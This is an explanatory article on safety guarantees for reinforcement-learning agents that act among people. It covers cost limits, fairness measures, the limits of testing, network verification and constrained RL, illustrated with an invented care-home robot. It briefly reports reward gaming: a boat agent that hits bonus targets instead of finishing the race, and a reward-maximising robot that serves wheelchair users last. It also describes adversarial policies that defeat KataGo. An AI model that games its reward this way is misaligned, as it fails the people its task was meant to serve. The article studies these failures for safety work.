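# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning among people: preventing injury and discrimination

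## What would it mean to guarantee the safety of an agent that learns among people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes the agent to increase its total reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to find good actions by trying them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance, recommendation, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models among the uses of reinforcement learning.

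Some of these agents act on people, so a failed trial can harm someone. A robot in a corridor may knock somebody over. A system that grants loans may unintentionally reject one group of applicants more often than another. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to offer guarantees against such harms. A guarantee is a statement, proved under listed assumptions, about whether or how often a harm can occur. The word "safe" can mean very different things in different guarantees.

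### A robot in a care home

A robot that carries meals and medicines in a care home might choose its routes, its speeds, and which waiting resident to serve first. It could harm people through physical contact or by making residents who use wheelchairs wait longer than others.

The robot is invented, but it resembles robots in the literature. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* describes a transport robot that opens doors and takes the lift by itself in a three-storey care facility with 24 apartments. The hospital robots in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* carry infusions along preprogrammed routes at 2.0 metres per second. The study plan in *Robots in Nursing Homes* has a patrol robot visit the rooms of "frequent fallers" twice on each round, which is already a rule that gives some residents more attention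 than others. The invented robot differs in that it learns such rules itself instead of following ones that people wrote.

The usual formal model for such an agent is the Markov decision process, which Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, write as a list of five parts, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states. One state describes one moment in full: where the robot is, where the people are, which trays are still on board.
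- $A$ is the set of actions, such as a speed, a turn or the next room.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition function, is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward for doing so, say 1 for each tray the robot delivers.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes; today the rule is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total

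$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the last step of a run and the expectation is an average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

The discount matters more for safety than it may seem. By a rule of thumb in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, a discount of 0.95 with ten decisions a second corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, in which the hospital robots would travel four metres down a corridor. A penalty for a collision five seconds away would be discounted to 8% of its full value.

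The reward also covers only what its designers included. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent that drove a boat in a race and learned to hit bonus targets along the track instead of heading for the finish, because the targets earned more reward. Similarly, a care-home robot rewarded only for delivering trays has no incentive to slow down for people. To learn, it must also explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know.

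Sensors complicate the problem further, because a real robot never has the state, only observations. These can mislead, since a picture of a door fits many places in a building with 24 similar doors. They are also high-dimensional. A position on a floor plan is a point in a space with two axes, but a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is a point in a space with 921,600. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than two million digits. An engineer cannot write down the right action for each image, and a robot will see only a tiny fraction of them in training.

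### What "interactive" covers

In the research literature, interactive reinforcement learning mostly means a person teaching the agent. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi survey systems in which a person watches the agent and corrects it, for instance by adding rewards to the ones it already gets, advising an action, or steering its exploration towards promising situations. A nurse who presses a button when the robot brakes too hard is adding a negative reward. But the press comes late, and the nurse may be judging the last half-second or the whole trip.

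People are also part of the environment. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) stresses that robots and people influence each other. A robot in a public space and nearby pedestrians plan around each other, and the pedestrians signal back when the robot signals them to move aside. This conflicts with the model above, which has one fixed transition function. Residents who have learned that the robot always yields will probably walk differently from residents whom it once startled. So a guarantee based on how people behaved last month may no longer hold, because the robot has changed their behaviour.

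The agent's decisions also affect people, including some who never meet it. When the robot turns left at the kitchen, for example, the resident in the last room waits longer. A plain Markov decision process does not represent this resident separately. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) extends the model to encode individuals and groups explicitly, and tests it on hiring, where the agent's decisions affect applicants, and on fraud detection, where they affect the customers whose transactions it flags.

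### Which harm?

Anyone who calls the care-home robot safe has to specify which harm is limited, how strictly, over what period, and under what assumptions.

Naming the harm is harder than it sounds. On 12 September 2025, in West Hollywood, a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney, a man with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter. It then braked, and Chaney ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports the company's explanation that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had put the robot in Chaney's way. The company said the robot then came to a full stop, which it considers the robot's "fail-safe state", because it sensed a pedestrian close by.

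A proof that a robot avoids one kind of harm does not generally show that it avoids others. If the harm is defined as the robot driving into a person, a full stop is safe almost by definition, and the robot may well have avoided that harm throughout. If the harm is any collision between the robot and a person, a full stop in front of an accelerating scooter is close to the worst available action. A third harm would be obstructing someone who cannot step off the pavement, which a robot could do without touching anybody.

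### On average, with high probability, or on every run

In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) sort safety limits into three levels by strength. To write them down, let $c(s_t, a_t)$ be the cost at step $t$, a number that counts harm and is separate from the reward. Here it is 1 if the robot touches someone at that step and 0 otherwise.

**On average.** The expected total cost of a run stays under a limit $d$:

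$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Let a run be one shift and let $d = 0.1$. The robot may then touch someone for one step in every tenth shift, or for a hundred steps in one shift out of a thousand, because both average 0.1 steps per shift. Shifts without contact can offset a shift with a lot of it. Constrained Markov decision processes, the subject of a later section, usually limit the average in this way.

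**With high probability.** The chance that a run contains any violation at all stays under $\delta$:

$$\Pr{}_\pi\big(c(s_t, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t \le H\big) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the robot may have one bad shift in a hundred, and the formula puts no limit on how bad that shift is.

**On every run.** No violation ever happens:

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every run}.$$

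If the guarantee must hold whatever happens next, the robot may take only actions that cannot lead to harm. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and shares a corridor with residents who walk at up to 1 metre per second. It needs one second and one metre to stop, and a resident walking towards it covers another metre in that second. So it may keep its speed only when it has more than two metres of free space ahead. In a full dining room, it will move very slowly or wait at the door, which delays the meal.

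An inequality that Wachi and colleagues use in their survey connects the first two levels. The probability of a violation can never exceed the expected total cost, because a run with a violation has a total cost of at least 1 and a run without one has a total of 0. Limiting the expected total to $d = 0.01$ therefore limits the probability to 1%, but a limit of $d = 2$ doesn't limit the probability at all, since no probability exceeds 1. A low probability of violation also doesn't guarantee a low expected cost. If a robot pins a resident against a wall for 500 steps in one shift out of a hundred, the probability of a violation is 0.01 and the expected cost is 5.

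*Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that methods built on expected cost often struggle to enforce a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe region. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) cover such bounds directly in the theory of *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but they found that training on the probability itself tended to stall learning, possibly because each run gives only one yes-or-no signal. For their experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone, they went back to an expected cost and set its limit low enough to imply nearly the probability they wanted. This approach is somewhat more cautious, because the limit on expected cost also rules out policies that the probability limit would have allowed.

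The probability can be defined for each time step, as Brunke and colleagues do, or for the whole run, as in the formula above. An agent making ten decisions a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If the steps were independent, even a one-in-a-million chance of contact at each step would add up to about a 25% chance of contact per shift.

A designer should choose the strength of a guarantee according to how serious a violation would be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and notes that they require accurate models and make the agent behave conservatively. It finds soft limits suitable for simulation, preferences, and violations from which the system can recover. By that standard, the care-home robot needs a hard limit on striking a frail person at speed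 and a soft limit on brushing against someone's sleeve.

### When the limit holds, and under which assumptions

A limit may hold only for the finished policy, or for every policy the agent uses while learning. The difference hardly matters for a robot that learns in a simulator, but it can be crucial for one that learns in the building, where it explores among residents. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework* repeats a point from earlier work that an agent learning by trial and error without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one.

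The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods with soft limits, which let the agent explore every action regardless of safety but need no explicit model of the agent or its environment. Provably safe methods offer hard guarantees during both learning and deployment. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also covers limits that must hold with probability 1 even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as settings where they would be useful. If a robot keeps learning for as long as it works, its training never ends, so only these stricter limits offer any guarantee.

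Brunke and colleagues state that any guarantee comes only from the assumptions and structure of the formal problem. The dining-room calculation assumed a walking speed of 1 metre per second. A resident who stumbles forward breaks that assumption, and the proof no longer covers what happens next. The calculation also assumed that the robot knows where the residents are. Throughout their review, Brunke and colleagues take measurements of the robot's state as given and leave aside the problem of estimating it. That is reasonable for a survey of control methods, but it is a large assumption for a robot that works from camera images.

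A proof's assumptions can also fail in the experiments that accompany it. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, violations stay under a stated bound throughout training. Their humanoid and drone policies showed few violations, but the researchers report that the experiments used fewer trial runs than the theorem requires and did not meet its condition on the size of the learning steps. They also have no tight figure for the bias in their estimates. The low number of violations is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not yet explain.

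### Unequal service

The robot can cause the second harm without any information about wheelchairs. Suppose the reward is 1 per delivery and the discount factor is 0.95 per minute. Two residents are waiting. One takes one minute to serve, and the other takes two because they have to turn a wheelchair round to reach the door. Serving the quicker resident first earns $0.95 + 0.95^3 \approx 1.81$, while the reverse order earns $0.95^2 + 0.95^3 \approx 1.76$. A policy that maximises reward will therefore serve the wheelchair user last every time. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that agents which maximise reward without regard to fairness can introduce disparities between groups, and the survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same observation.

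Hiding the protected attribute (a trait such as race, sex, age or disability, where law or choice restricts unequal treatment) does not help because other features predict it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Here, the length of the handover predicts the attribute.

Two measures of group fairness recur in this literature. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean the favourable outcome, here a delivery within ten minutes, and let $Y = 1$ mean that the person qualifies for it, here that the request is urgent. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of the favourable outcome across the groups:

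$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, asks for equal rates among those who qualify:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1).$$

In practice people allow a small difference $\delta$ between the two rates, as *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) does for demographic parity. Invented figures for two months in the care home show how the measures can give different results.

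| | Wheelchair users | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| Requests each month | 50 | 150 |
| Urgent requests among them | 20 | 30 |
| March: fast deliveries, all requests | 20 (40%) | 60 (40%) |
| March: fast deliveries, urgent requests | 10 (50%) | 27 (90%) |
| April: fast deliveries, all requests | 21 (42%) | 39 (26%) |
| April: fast deliveries, urgent requests | 18 (90%) | 27 (90%) |

In March, the robot satisfied demographic parity exactly, but half the urgent deliveries to wheelchair users were late. It equalized the rates by making fast deliveries that nobody urgently needed. Hardt and colleagues object that parity allows this, because a decision-maker can choose well in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the percentages match. Their second objection is that even a flawless robot can fail parity. A robot that was fast for every urgent request and for no other would have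 rates of 40% and 20%, so it would satisfy equal opportunity but fail parity, as the robot did in April.

One practical advantage of parity, noted in *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018), is that it does not depend on the true value of $Y$, which is often hard to define, observe or measure. In the care home, somebody has to mark a request as urgent. If staff do so less readily for wheelchair users, equal opportunity will appear to be satisfied because the neglected requests are recorded as non-urgent. Neither measure protects a particular person. In its experiments, *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* found that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals do not necessarily imply one another.

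If the limit on contact with people is zero, one contact shows that the robot broke it. Discrimination appears only in a record of many decisions, because even a fair system delivers some lunches late. The record has to be fairly long. With 50 requests from one group, 150 from the other and a fast-delivery rate near 40%, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 16 percentage points in most months, and halving that figure takes four times as many requests. A limit on every step is natural for contact but has no obvious meaning for a rate. A shield, a component that checks each action before the robot carries it out, can stop the robot from driving into someone, but it can detect unequal service only if it keeps count of earlier deliveries.

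Anyone can at least check the record without examining the policy. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, true outcome and protected attribute. They also prove that these measures are limited, since quite different causes can produce identical statistics. The care home's figures for March would look the same whether the robot had learned to put off slow handovers or the wheelchair users lived furthest from the kitchen.

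## Why can a neural-network policy not simply be tested or inspected?

The care-home robot's policy is a black box. Its owner can run it on any input, see which action comes out, and read the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but nobody understands its inner workings well enough to predict what it will do. An engineer could test the policy for a long time, prove something about the network mathematically, or translate it into a form that people can read. These methods give useful information, but for a robot that works from camera images, they fall far short of establishing an upper limit on how often it will hurt somebody.

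### How long a test would have to last

Suppose the robot fails with the same unknown probability $p$ in every trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A sensible upper limit for $p$ after a clean record is the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

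For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. After 300 trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

If a trial is one hour of work and the target is at most one failure per million hours, the test needs about three million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would take 342 years, and a thousand robots on eight-hour shifts would take 375 days. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. A much shorter test would provide little evidence, because a robot that fails ten times as often as the target allows has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 hours without a failure.

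The derivation assumes that $p$ is the same in every trial, but each learning update produces a new policy with its own failure rate, so the count of trials starts again from zero. If the robot learns every night, the only direct evidence about today's policy is today's eight hours, which rule out little more than a failure every three hours. Earlier hours could still count if someone analysed the network and proved that the update had barely changed the robot's behaviour. Simulation can supply many more hours, but the limit on the failure rate then applies to simulated residents. The limit is also looser for any group of people who appear in few trials, as discussed in a later section.

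The same arithmetic applies when people judge the robot's behaviour. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes that human auditors mark segments of a robot's behaviour as acceptable or not, and that the robot come with a sheet listing the share of acceptable segments for each task. Even if auditors approved all of 300 segments, the true rate of bad segments could still be nearly one in a hundred. Bharadhwaj also concedes that people cannot realistically watch a robot through hours or days of training.

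### What a good record can hide

A test shows how a policy behaves only in situations like those tested. The clearest evidence of what testing can miss comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and it made only legal moves.

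The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. It loses to amateurs, so it did not win by playing Go well. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, explains that the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo does not save the ring, and its estimate of its own chances stays high for many moves after the game is lost. Human experts can use the same trick without a computer. More search helps KataGo only partly, since Wang and colleagues' attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

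A natural reply is that KataGo's developer can now train the weakness away. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this in three ways:

- **Training on examples of the trick.** The resulting network never lost to the original adversary. After some further training, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same trick. Another adversary found an unrelated one, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.
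- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final network beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the network's compute, beat it 81% of the time when it searched 512 positions per move.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and the new program fell for the trick too.

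They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains by playing against copies of itself and so may never encounter certain positions.

These win rates do not predict how often a robot would injure people, because the attackers deliberately looked for failures and could play as many games as they liked, while care home residents generally aren't trying to make a robot fail. But the system's excellent average play, after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, did not reveal a mistake that a novice can learn to avoid. A robot may similarly work well for thousands of shifts and then fail when it encounters a walking frame of an unfamiliar shape.

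### Proving something about the network

Formal verification checks a network's output for every input in a set, rather than for a sample of inputs. The user specifies the set and a condition on the output, for example that the network always brakes when the distance reading is below 2 metres and the speed reading is above 1 metre per second. The verifier either proves that the condition holds or finds an input that breaks it.

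Most of the difficulty comes from the units inside the network. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it is either on and outputs $z$, or off and outputs 0. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse.

A network with two units shows how a proof works. Let the input $x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the output be $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, a verifier might first bound each unit separately. Each is at most 1, but this only proves that their sum is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, the second unit is 0 and the output is $x$, which is at most 1. If $x < 0$, the first unit is 0 and the output is $-x$, which is also at most 1. This proof needs only two cases, but a network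 with $n$ units can require up to $2^n$, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

Faster methods avoid most of these splits, but probably no method is fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always efficient. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a list of clauses. Let each input lie between 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", the unit

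$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of all such units is 0 exactly when every clause holds. Two further units per variable compute $\max(0,x) - \max(0,2x-1)$, which is 0 only when $x$ is 0 or 1, and so rule out answers in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether both totals can be 0 would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. In the other direction, anyone who is given the right on-off pattern can check it efficiently, so the problem is no harder than the rest of its class.

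NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verification tools have done much better in practice. Reluplex postpones splitting a unit into cases for as long as possible. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that it can still need exponentially many cases but has worked well on larger networks than earlier methods could handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. One set of problems was a hundred 3-SAT puzzles written as networks, and at least two tools solved them all.

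The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the problems set for it allow only one pixel to change. Designers had shrunk the vision transformers to at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible, and these transformers labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list at least one wrong result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, including 94 for the tool in fourth place.

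For a robot, what the proofs cover matters more than the size of the network. In the image problems, a proof typically covers only images very close to one picture. One benchmark from indoor robotics tests whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves slightly, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second covers that distance in five microseconds. The best tools settled 99 of these 100 problems. But the care home needs a proof that covers every image showing a resident in the way, and nobody can write down that set of images.

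### From the network to the collision

Even a perfect proof about the network would not show that the robot is safe, because harm depends on what happens after many decisions in a row. The best-studied example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn instructions for unmanned aircraft. Its policy consists of 45 small networks with 300 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the networks never output the all-clear when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, within a limit of about two minutes per question.

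Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They began with all the states in which the aircraft are dangerously close and worked backwards in one-second steps, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads there. To make this feasible, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which they refined until they found collisions in the original, unrounded system. They found these collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

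Verifying the whole loop is much harder than verifying one decision. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the system by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon_t\big)\,\delta,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $F$ describes how the state changes by itself, $u$ is the network, $B$ translates its output into motion, $\epsilon_t$ is a disturbance and $\delta$ is the length of a step. A proof about ten seconds of driving, with ten decisions a second, has to follow a hundred copies of the network in a chain, and small inaccuracies in the bounds can grow from one copy to the next. Akinwande and colleagues improve on earlier tools by refining the bounds on the network and on the motion together. They still describe the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems as beyond the leading solvers.

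Physics supplies most of $F$ for an aircraft, but no one has an equation for how a resident reacts to a robot. A verifier can instead allow for all movements by the resident at up to 1 metre per second, but then it may find no proof for a robot that moves at a useful speed. If the engineer assumes that residents are more predictable, the proof becomes easier but covers less of what residents do.

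### Turning the policy into something readable

One could replace the network with a simpler policy that does nearly the same. VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) copies a trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the nearest person is less than 2 metres away. Fitting a tree to a recording of the network's behaviour tends to work badly, because the tree's small errors lead to states that the recording doesn't contain. VIPER therefore runs the tree, looks up what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, adds these answers to the data, and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

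Such trees are easy to verify. A tree with ten levels of questions has at most 1,024 endpoints. Each endpoint gives one action for a simple range of inputs, so a program can check them one by one. Other researchers look for policies that are short programs, such as a rule that sets the speed in proportion to the free space ahead.

The proof covers the decision tree but not the neural network it was copied from, so the robot has to run the tree and do without any skill the tree failed to copy. The tree's questions also have to use inputs that a reader can understand, such as the distance to the nearest person rather than the brightness of a single pixel. On a robot with only cameras, another neural network has to estimate that distance. This perception network is still a black box, and its mistakes can be just as dangerous.

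Interpretability research tries to find out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher might find a unit that responds to people, switch it off, and observe that the robot no longer brakes. This is good evidence about one mechanism, but a guarantee would also have to exclude every other mechanism that could make the robot drive on, and in 2026 interpretability methods do not provide that for large networks. Researchers would also have to notice which concepts a network lacks. For example, Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs such as KataGo fail to represent cyclic groups of stones, which amateurs easily learn to recognise.

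### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

Checking that a policy never receives a protected attribute does not rule out discrimination, because another input, such as the handover time in the earlier example, can stand in for the attribute. Researchers call such inputs proxies. A verifier could also prove that changing the attribute alone never changes the decision, but a network that never receives the attribute passes this check automatically, even if it relies on a proxy.

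Two ordinary facts about deliveries could let the care-home robot infer that a resident probably uses a wheelchair, even though its designers deleted that information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of the residents use wheelchairs, so the odds that a given resident does are 1 to 3. Handovers are slow for 80% of wheelchair users and 10% of the others, so a slow handover multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 3, or a probability of 73%. Suppose also that 90% of wheelchair users and 30% of the others live on the ground floor, and that within each group the floor is unrelated to the handover time. A ground-floor room then multiplies the odds by another three, to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

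Even without this inference, the earlier reward-maximising policy, which postpones slow handovers, would postpone them for 80% of wheelchair users and 10% of other users. The designers could also delete the handover time, but the robot needs it to plan its route, and the floor would remain as a proxy. A user embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a person's behaviour. In an embedding or a camera image, the attribute may not correspond to any single number, even though many numbers together predict it.

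Deleting the attribute from the records also makes the problem harder to detect. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both compare rates between groups, so measuring either requires knowing which group each person belongs to. If the attribute is withheld at all, it is usually better to withhold it only from the policy and keep it available to auditors.

### Constraining a policy that nobody can read

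*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists current obstacles to verifying neural networks, including scalability and the limited range of expressible properties. For reinforcement learning, it adds the difficulty of building correct and useful models of the environment. It also mentions researchers who constrain the results of learning in advance instead of verifying them afterwards.

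Engineers can instead leave the policy opaque and put limits around it. Constrained reinforcement learning builds a limit on harm into training. Shields and safety filters check the policy's actions while it runs. Engineers can also run statistical safety tests on recorded data to decide whether to release a new policy.

Checking an action can be far easier than checking a network, because the check only has to cover the present situation. A few lines of code can check ten times a second whether the robot has the two metres of free space from the corridor example, and brake if it does not, whatever the network proposes. This guarantee depends on the distance sensor, the brakes and the assumed walking speed of the residents, but not on the network's weights.

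## What does constrained reinforcement learning guarantee?

The usual formal model in constrained reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process, adds the cost $c(s,a)$ and the limit $d$ to the ordinary Markov decision process. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, training has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

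A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit. For example, one cost could measure contact with people, another blocked doorways, and a third unequal service, which a later section discusses.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost would be simpler than setting a limit, but the penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot collected its reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. The manager of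 a care home can, however, state a limit such as "at most one contact in ten shifts" and later check whether it was met.

### Two routes from the kitchen

Suppose the care-home robot can take either of two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 and carries a collision risk of 0.04. The slow one earns 6 with a risk of 0.01. A collision costs 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.02 per trip. If the robot takes the fast route on a fraction $p$ of its trips, the limit requires

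$$0.04\,p + 0.01\,(1-p) \le 0.02, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The best policy therefore takes the fast route with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$, for an average reward of $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6 \approx 7.33$. A policy that always makes the same choice would have to go slowly and would earn 6.

So an average limit of 0.02 permits trips with a risk of 0.04, because the slow trips stay well under the limit. Over 300 trips, the robot would be expected to have six collisions, four of them on the 100 fast trips. A robot that always went slowly would be expected to have three. If the limit applied to each trip separately, the robot could not take the fast route. Applying it to the average instead raises the reward by 1.33 per trip and doubles the expected number of collisions, and residents along the fast route bear most of the increase.

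Achiam and colleagues note that linear programming finds the exact optimal policy when a problem is small and all its probabilities are known. The care-home robot's problem is large and some of its probabilities are unknown, so the robot has to learn from trials.

### A price on collisions

The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, replaces the limit with a price. The policy is trained on reward minus price times cost, and the price $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, changes after every round:

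$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost, changes. If the last round's cost exceeded the limit, the multiplier rises and training penalizes cost more heavily in the next policy. If the cost stayed below the limit, the multiplier falls.

The right penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the two routes in the example equally attractive, so $10 - 0.04\lambda = 6 - 0.01\lambda$, which gives $\lambda \approx 133$. This weight also measures how much the limit reduces the operator's reward. Loosening the limit by 0.001 would raise the average reward by about 0.133.

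The penalty weight may not settle at the right value. Suppose it starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 1,000, and the robot always switches completely to whichever route is better at the current weight. The robot takes the fast route for the first seven rounds, and the weight rises by 20 each time until it reaches 140. The slow route is now better, so the weight drops by 10 to 130, where the fast route is better again. One fast round raises the weight to 150, two slow rounds bring it back to 130, and this cycle repeats forever. Over each cycle, the robot takes the fast route exactly a third of the time and the risk averages 0.02, but the risk in any single round is either 0.04 or 0.01.

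A neural network changes more gradually than this robot, but its cost also tends to swing around the limit, because the penalty weight adjusts only after the cost has changed. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a four-legged robot trained this way roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, around update 350. Then its cost rose too fast for the penalty weight to keep up. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the delay by adding a term for the latest change in cost, so that the penalty weight can start to rise while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

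### Which policy does the theorem cover?

Many convergence theorems for the Lagrangian method apply to a mixture of all the policies that training produced. To use the mixture, an engineer would have to store every policy and draw one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may violate the limit badly. In practice, engineers deploy the last policy, which these theorems don't cover. If training in the two-route example stopped after a fast round, the robot would take the fast route on every trip, at twice the permitted risk.

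Last-iterate convergence is the property that the final policy itself approaches the best permitted one. Lu and colleagues obtain it with an older technique from optimisation, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty. Written for costs, and without a term that does not depend on the policy, each round maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\!\Big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big)^2,$$

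where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square, each additional bit of cost is more expensive than the one before, so the robot no longer jumps from one route to the other. With $\beta = 10{,}000$ and their rule for updating the price, the share of fast trips in the example falls from 78% in the first round to 56%, 44% and 39%, and approaches one third. Every policy along the way still breaks the limit. The improvement concerns where training ends.

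For problems with finitely many states and actions, Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The number of gradient computations grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by about 64. They prove a similar result for policies that score actions by a weighted sum of fixed features. In experiments with neural networks, the method did about as well as established ones.

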